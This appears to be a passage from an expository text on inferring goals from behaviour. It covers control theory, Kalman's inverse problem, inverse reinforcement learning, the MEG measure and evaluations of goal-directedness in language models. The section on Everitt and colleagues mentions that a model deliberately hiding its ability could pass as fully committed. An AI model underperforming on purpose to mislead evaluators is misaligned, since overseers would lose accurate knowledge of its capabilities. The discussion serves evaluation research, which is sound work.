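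Explaining behaviour by a moving target rules something out only if an observer can identify what moves the target without looking at that behaviour. Fever meets this condition. Aspirin blocks production of the chemical messenger that raises the reference temperature, so it should lower a feverish patient's temperature but have little effect on a healthy person or an overheated runner, which is what doctors find. The hamster's reference weight follows the length of the day, so an experimenter can bring on the winter weight in July by controlling the light. In the octopus, an experimenter can change the reference by removing a gland. Nobody has found anything comparable for the seal pup's play, and until someone does, a reference that rises whenever the pup plays and falls whenever it stops will fit anything the pup does.

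## Can a system's goal be identified from its behaviour?

Researchers could show what changes the hamster's target because they already suspected it was a weight. An observer often has no idea which quantity a system controls, or whether it controls any. Powers devised his test for this situation. The observer picks a candidate variable, disturbs it, and checks whether the system cancels the effect.

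Powers and colleagues outlined an early form of the test in 1960. The disturbance has to be one the system can resist. If a variable stays nearly constant under every kind of disturbance the observer can think of, it is probably the variable the system senses.

### Disturbing a candidate variable

In a demonstration from Powers's 1973 book, an experimenter and a subject hold opposite ends of two rubber bands knotted together. The subject tries to keep the knot above a dot on the table. Whenever the experimenter's hand moves left, the subject's hand moves right by the same distance, so an onlooker may well think the subject is trying to mirror the experimenter.

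Changing one band distinguishes the two guesses. Let e and s be the positions of the experimenter's and the subject's hands, measured from the dot. If each band pulls in proportion to its length and the bands are equally stiff, the knot lies at (e + s)/2, and keeping it on the dot requires s = −e. If the experimenter's band is twice as stiff, the knot lies at (2e + s)/3. Suppose the experimenter then moves 10 centimetres. A subject who mirrors the experimenter also moves 10, which leaves the knot 3.3 centimetres off the dot, while a subject who controls the knot moves 20.

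The psychologist Richard Marken turned the test into a computer program. Several shapes drift about a screen, each with its own random disturbance, and the mouse moves all of them equally. The user silently chooses one and holds it still. To cancel the first shape's disturbance d₁, the user must move the mouse by −d₁, so the second shape moves by d₂ − d₁. If the disturbances are independent and equally large, the second shape's position has twice the variance it would have with the hand at rest. The program can therefore tell which shape the user chose.

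Resistance to a push does not by itself show control, because a cart on a spring resists as firmly as a cart with a controller. Powers's fuller version of the test adds a step in which the observer stops the system from sensing the variable. If the observer hides the knot behind a card, the subject can no longer keep it on the dot, whereas a spring has no sensor to block.

A system's goal is also harder to identify when variables change together. In the heated room, the thermometer's reading normally rises and falls with the air temperature, so any test that relies on changes in the weather will seem to show that the system controls both. Putting a candle beside the thermometer separates the two, because a controller with integral action then holds the reading at 20 °C while the room cools to 12 °C.

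The value a variable settles at may not be the reference either. The room with K = 4 settles at 16 °C when it is 0 °C outdoors, although its dial is set to 20 °C. An observer can still find the reference by waiting for warmer weather and noting the room's temperature when the heater stops supplying heat, which happens when it is 20 °C both indoors and out.

Powers and colleagues warn that a strong enough force overwhelms a system. Its higher loops may then reset the references of the lower ones, so that an animal, for example, switches from fighting to fleeing. An observer who pushes too hard may wrongly conclude that the system was not defending anything. A clear positive result does not identify a single goal either, because the subject who controls the position of the knot also controls the angle of the elbow, and perhaps the experimenter's good opinion of them. Powers and colleagues accept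 that an observer could correctly describe the same behaviour at many levels.

### Kalman's inverse problem

Identifying the variable a system controls does not show how much effort the system would put into controlling it. Engineers can specify this trade-off between accuracy and effort with a quadratic cost function. A designer usually starts with the cost function and looks for a controller that minimises it. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), the engineer Rudolf Kalman started with a controller and asked which quadratic cost functions, if any, it minimises.

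The plant x' = x + u moves away from 0 if left alone. Adding the controller u = −kx gives x' = −(k − 1)x, so x returns to 0 whenever k is above 1. All controllers with k above 1 bring x to 0 from any starting point and recover from a temporary push, so they all have the same goal by the criteria of plasticity and persistence.

Now suppose the controller is minimising

∫(qx² + ru²) dt,

where q is the price of error, which may be zero but not negative, and r is the price of effort, which is positive. Starting from x = 1, the state follows x = e^(−(k−1)t). The total squared error is therefore 1/(2(k − 1)), and the total squared effort is k² times as much, which makes the cost

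(q + rk²) / (2(k − 1)).

Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives

q/r = k² − 2k = k(k − 2).

The right-hand side is negative for any k between 1 and 2, so none of those gains minimises a cost of this form.

| Gain k | Total squared error | Total squared effort | q/r that makes k best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 2.25 | None (−0.75) |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 3 |
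| 4 | 0.17 | 2.67 | 8 |

The controller with k = 1.5 reaches its target, but k = 2 does so with half the error and less effort, because a weaker correction has to act against the plant for longer. No non-negative weights on error and effort could make 1.5 the better choice. The controller with k = 3 behaves as if error were weighted three times as heavily as effort. The controller with k = 2 is a borderline case. It brings x to 0 with the least effort, which is optimal when error has no weight (q = 0) and x must reach 0. If x were allowed to grow without limit, doing nothing would be optimal instead.

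Kalman's general condition is that feedback must not enlarge a disturbance to the measured signal at any frequency. Suppose the sensor in the example reads 1 too high. With k = 3 the reading settles at −0.5, so feedback has halved the size of the disturbance. With k = 1.5 it settles at −2, which is twice the size of the original disturbance.

The calculation assumes that the designer knew the plant's dynamics when choosing the gain. For a plant x' = ax + u, the formula becomes q/r = k² − 2ak. A designer who wanted q/r = 0.75 and wrongly believed that a was 0.5 would have chosen k = 1.5. So if an observer finds that k = 1.5 fits no cost function, the designer may have had a sensible preference but a false belief about the plant.

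An observer who may use any cost at all can always find one that fits. The integral

∫(u + kx)² dt

is never negative, and it is zero when u = −kx, so it fits every k. It even fits k = 0.5, with which x runs away. Such a cost attributes to the controller only the goal of doing what it does. Kalman's version of the question has an informative answer because it restricts the costs in advance, and some controllers that hold a target fail to fit.

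### Goals and mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning poses the same problem for Markov decision processes. The observer sees a policy and tries to infer the reward that explains it, usually because the observer is a machine meant to help the person it is watching. Most methods assume that the person chooses the best action, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, such as giving too little weight to the future.

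Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, allow for a person to make any kind of mistake. They describe the person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. They prove that every reward is compatible with every policy under some planner, because a planner can produce π whatever the reward is.

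Imagine a householder who turns the heating on when the room is below 20 °C and off when it is above. Four explanations fit equally well:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| A room near 20 °C | Takes the best action |
| A room far from 20 °C | Takes the worst action |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed rule |
| To press whichever button she in fact presses | Takes the action with the greatest immediate reward |

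The second row fits the behaviour because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the policy unchanged. The last row is another form of Kalman's empty cost.

Watching her in more houses would not show which explanation is right. More environments can resolve some ambiguities about a person who always acts optimally, but here all four explanations predict the same action everywhere. They differ only in what would be good for her. A helpful machine would warm the room under the first explanation and leave it cold under the second. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever a helper does, its loss is at least half the worst possible for some possible reward.

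Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation wouldn't identify the right one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the planner and the reward. Any compatible pair produces the policy, so its program can't be much shorter than a program for the policy alone. The empty explanations are close to this minimum because they add only a few instructions to the policy. A realistic account of a person's wants and biases contains more information than the policy, so they argue that it is longer. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length. These results are only "semi-formal", in their words, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and nobody has settled which languages are reasonable.

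They conclude that the observer needs assumptions that observation alone cannot supply, which they call normative assumptions. One such assumption is that people who regret an action usually made a mistake. People often agree about who is being irrational, which suggests that they already share such assumptions. The observer could also give the householder more time to think and see whether the room gets closer to 20 °C, but that helps only if extra thought makes her choices better by her own standards.

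The theorem limits what an observer can infer from behaviour, but an engineer who can open up a thermostat can also examine its mechanism. The dial, which sets the reference, is separate from the comparator, so the engineer can change the reference without altering the rest of the mechanism.

### Scoring a hypothesis about a goal

A researcher can also choose a model of mistakes in advance and test how well a given goal then predicts the behaviour, as MacDermott, Fox and colleagues do in "Measuring Goal-Directedness" (2024). They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. Their measure gives a number, whereas the algorithm in "Discovering Agents" gives only a yes or no.

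For each level of success that a system could achieve at a given goal, they take the most random policy that achieves it, since this adds no further assumptions about the system. When there is a single decision, these policies choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes nearly certain. If p_β is the resulting probability and n the number of actions, maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is

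MEG = max over β of the average of [log p_β(action) − log(1/n)].

For a series of decisions, the terms add up.

In their example, a mouse sees whether some cheese is on the left or the right and goes toward it with probability 0.8. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting β is log 2, which predicts the right move with probability 0.8. The average log probability is then

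0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50,

compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. The score measures evidence. Each move by the first mouse favours the cheese hypothesis over pure chance by a factor of about 1.2, so twenty moves favour it by roughly 47 to 1.

Doubling all the utilities leaves the score unchanged, because β halves to compensate. A system that cannot affect the outcome scores 0. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19, because β may be negative. The measure therefore treats the first two householders in the table alike. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

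When nobody knows the goal, the researcher tries a whole class of utility functions and keeps the one that predicts the system's behaviour best. The class must not include utilities that depend directly on the system's own actions, or every fixed habit would get the top score for the same reason that (u + kx)² fits every gain. MacDermott and colleagues exclude such utilities by having the researcher specify which outcomes the utility may depend on. The score depends on which outcomes the researcher picks. Suppose a mouse always turns right, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. The mouse scores 0 if the chosen outcome is getting the cheese, and 0.69 if it is being on the right.

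Larger problems also allow higher scores. With thirty possible actions, the maximum for one decision is 3.4, so a poor chess player may outscore a perfect mouse. A low score can mean either weak motivation or weak ability. A mouse that always follows its sense of smell, which is wrong one time in five, gets the same 0.19 as a mouse that has a perfect sense of smell but ignores it one time in five.

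### Ability that a model does not use

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these two cases. They define goal-directedness as a tendency to use available abilities for a given goal, and measure it by

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀).

Here R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R_c is what the model would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means full use, and a score of 0 means the model does no better than chance. A model with poor abilities can therefore still score 1.

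The tests use simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height. For an 8-centimetre block, the standard deviation is 0.8 centimetres for a single reading and 0.2 centimetres for the average of sixteen.

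To find R_c, the researchers gave the same model the easier task of estimating the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of this size and always picks the two blocks that look tallest. With five blocks, a random pair has an average total height of 15 centimetres and the best pair 17.5. If the simulated builder averages 17.3 and the model's own towers average 16.6, the model's score is 1.6/2.3, or 0.70. The score is below 1 because the model measured less carefully than it can.

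Three further tasks required the model to divide blocks into two towers of similar height. In the first, it only had to name the division. In the second, it had to carry out the division despite random slips and irrelevant text. In the third, it also had to take measurements. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

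Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. All the models took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower without doing so. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level it was capable of. The ranking of the models was roughly the same across tasks, which suggests the score reflects something about the model as well as the task.

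Newer models have replaced all eight, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The method also depends on the model doing its best in the easy version. If a model is equally careless in both versions, the researchers will underestimate its ability, and its score will be close to 1, as if it were fully committed. The same would happen if a model deliberately hid its ability. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small tasks need less motivation. They also measure only the goal in the prompt. A model whose training rewarded short answers may take few measurements because it is trying to keep its answer short.

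### Behaviour together with internal representations

A system may also fail at a goal it is pursuing because it has false beliefs, as the example of the designer who misjudged the plant showed. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for such beliefs inside a language model in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Their agent, OpenAI's small open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, has to navigate a square grid with walls. It sees the whole grid as text and makes one move at a time.

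Arghal and colleagues first examined only the agent's behaviour. On grids 7 squares wide, 97.3 per cent of its moves were optimal, compared with 78.7 per cent on grids 15 squares wide. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the agent was not just favouring one direction. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key first. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. The key also drew 75 per cent of the moves that were not optimal. The researchers suspect that the model had learned during training that keys in games mean progress.

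They then trained a second, much smaller network to reconstruct the grid from the agent's internal activity just before it began to reason. This network identified the contents of about 70 per cent of the squares. It placed the agent and the exit within two squares of their true positions on average, but recovered the walls poorly. The researchers treat the reconstructed grid as the agent's map and ask which moves make sense on it.

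On average, 57.9 per cent of the agent's mistakes were optimal moves on the reconstructed map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from an imprecise picture of the grid, which would mean the agent was still pursuing the exit. That may be right, but some mistakes would match the map by chance. In mazes with only one route, 37.4 per cent of mistakes matched, and a random wrong move could match up to a third of the time if the map had a single best move. The agent's moves also fitted the true grid slightly better than the reconstructed map, averaging 87 per cent against 82.5 per cent over the five grid sizes. The researchers attribute this to their method, which forces the map to show one exact position each for the agent and the exit. Allowing several positions improved the fit, but it also makes more moves count as correct.

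It is also unclear whether the agent uses the map. The researchers replaced parts of its internal activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the exit was somewhere else. Replacing a single layer at the places where they had read the map did not change the agent's moves. The moves changed only when they replaced every layer at once, either where the model reads in the grid or just before it outputs a move. An observer can therefore read a rough map from the model without knowing whether the map guides the agent's moves.

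### The case against an objective measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that all such work rests on a mistake. In their view, measurements show only how well a system fits the model the researcher applies to it, and cannot reveal goal-directedness as an objective property of the system.

Some counterexamples to MEG are technical. If there is no cheese in the grid, every policy is equally good at finding it, so a mouse searching hard looks no different from one wandering. The same is true if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. MEG is 0 in both cases. Its defenders can say that a zero means there is no evidence of a goal, and that an experimenter should put the mouse in a grid where its choices matter. This is a reasonable rule for testing, but it means a single score cannot show that a goal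 is absent.

Another objection is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, protein, or relief from hunger, or it may have learned to look for anything yellow. Experiments can distinguish many of these goals, for example by offering the mouse yellow plastic and white cheese, but there are always finer distinctions left to test. The example of the cat at the mousehole had the same problem with only two candidate goals. A defender can answer that every scientific claim goes beyond the evidence in this way, and that an observer needs to distinguish only the goals that would lead to importantly different behaviour. That answer works for prediction, but it means that the observer's interests partly determine which goal to report.

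Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. Each mouse's best move now depends on what the other will do, which in turn depends on what the other expects it to do. The calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions, which is a serious practical obstacle to measuring agents that deal with people or with each other. This difficulty doesn't show that the answer depends on the observer, since many objective quantities are too hard to compute.

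Their own experiment tested whether a system's goal can be read from its internals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained another network to tell from the raw weights which task each had learned. It did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in the weights, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. The result does show that this way of reading the weights fails. But an investigator with the data for both tasks could run each network on both and see which one it gets right, so unless a network happens to be good at both, its weights must contain the answer in some form.

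A broader reply is that a quantity can be objective even if it depends on a frame of reference. For example, a passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track. Likewise, two researchers who agree on the variables, the possible goals and the model of mistakes will calculate the same MEG. Rajcic and Søgaard could answer that physics has rules for converting between frames, while no such rule converts a score for cheese into a score for being on the right. They accept the measures as tools if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions are suitable.

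Their alternative is to put AI agents into realistic simulations and watch what they do, without first assigning them goals. Simulations may well reveal dangerous behaviour that nobody thought to look for. But an agent will eventually face situations that no simulation included, and predicting what it will do there requires some account of what its past actions had in common, such as a goal.

### Fact, projection or heuristic

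Okasha asks whether the goals that biologists attribute to living things are objective facts, projections of human psychology, or useful fictions. He gives a different answer for each of three uses of the word "goal".

He is most sceptical about the broad use of "goal", which covers kidneys, embryos and migrating salmon. Learning how a salmon finds its home stream doesn't help a biologist understand how a tadpole becomes a frog. People also tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none. Perhaps all these processes have in common is that they remind people of someone trying to do something.

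Neither point is decisive. A tendency to see purposes explains why people make mistakes about them, but it does not show that every judgement about purpose is mistaken. Knowledge of one feedback loop can also help to explain another. Engineers knew that integral action removes a lasting error long before Yi and colleagues found integral action in a bacterium, and the mathematics was the same. This supports treating feedback control as a real category. It gives less support to Okasha's wider class, because not everything in that class works by feedback.

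In the study of animal behaviour, a goal usually means a mental representation of an outcome that helps to cause an action. Okasha thinks some attributions of goals in this sense are probably true, and experiments can count for or against them. In a test that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed, a rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for example by making the rat ill after it eats. If the rat keeps pressing as before, the pressing is a habit. If it stops, it was presumably pressing to get the food. Dickinson also required that the animal learn when a different action starts to produce the reward, but Okasha considers this requirement too strict.

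An observer can easily mistake a simple rule for planning. Portia spiders hunt by making long detours around obstacles, even when they lose sight of the prey on the way. Experiments have shown that they follow a simple rule, turning according to whether they see horizontal lines, although they appear to survey the ground and plan a route. Saying that the spider plans its route would be anthropomorphic and would hide the mechanism. But an experimenter can distinguish the two explanations by changing the lines without changing the route to the prey.

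The third use comes from evolutionary biology, where researchers describe an organism as if it were trying to maximise its fitness. Okasha regards this as a heuristic that works because most of an organism's traits serve the same end. The heuristic fails when traits serve different ends, as in an ant infected by the lancet liver fluke. The parasite makes the ant climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp itself to the tip, where a sheep, the parasite's next host, may eat it. The rest of the ant's behaviour still serves the ant, so a biologist who assumes the ant has one goal will not understand what it is doing.
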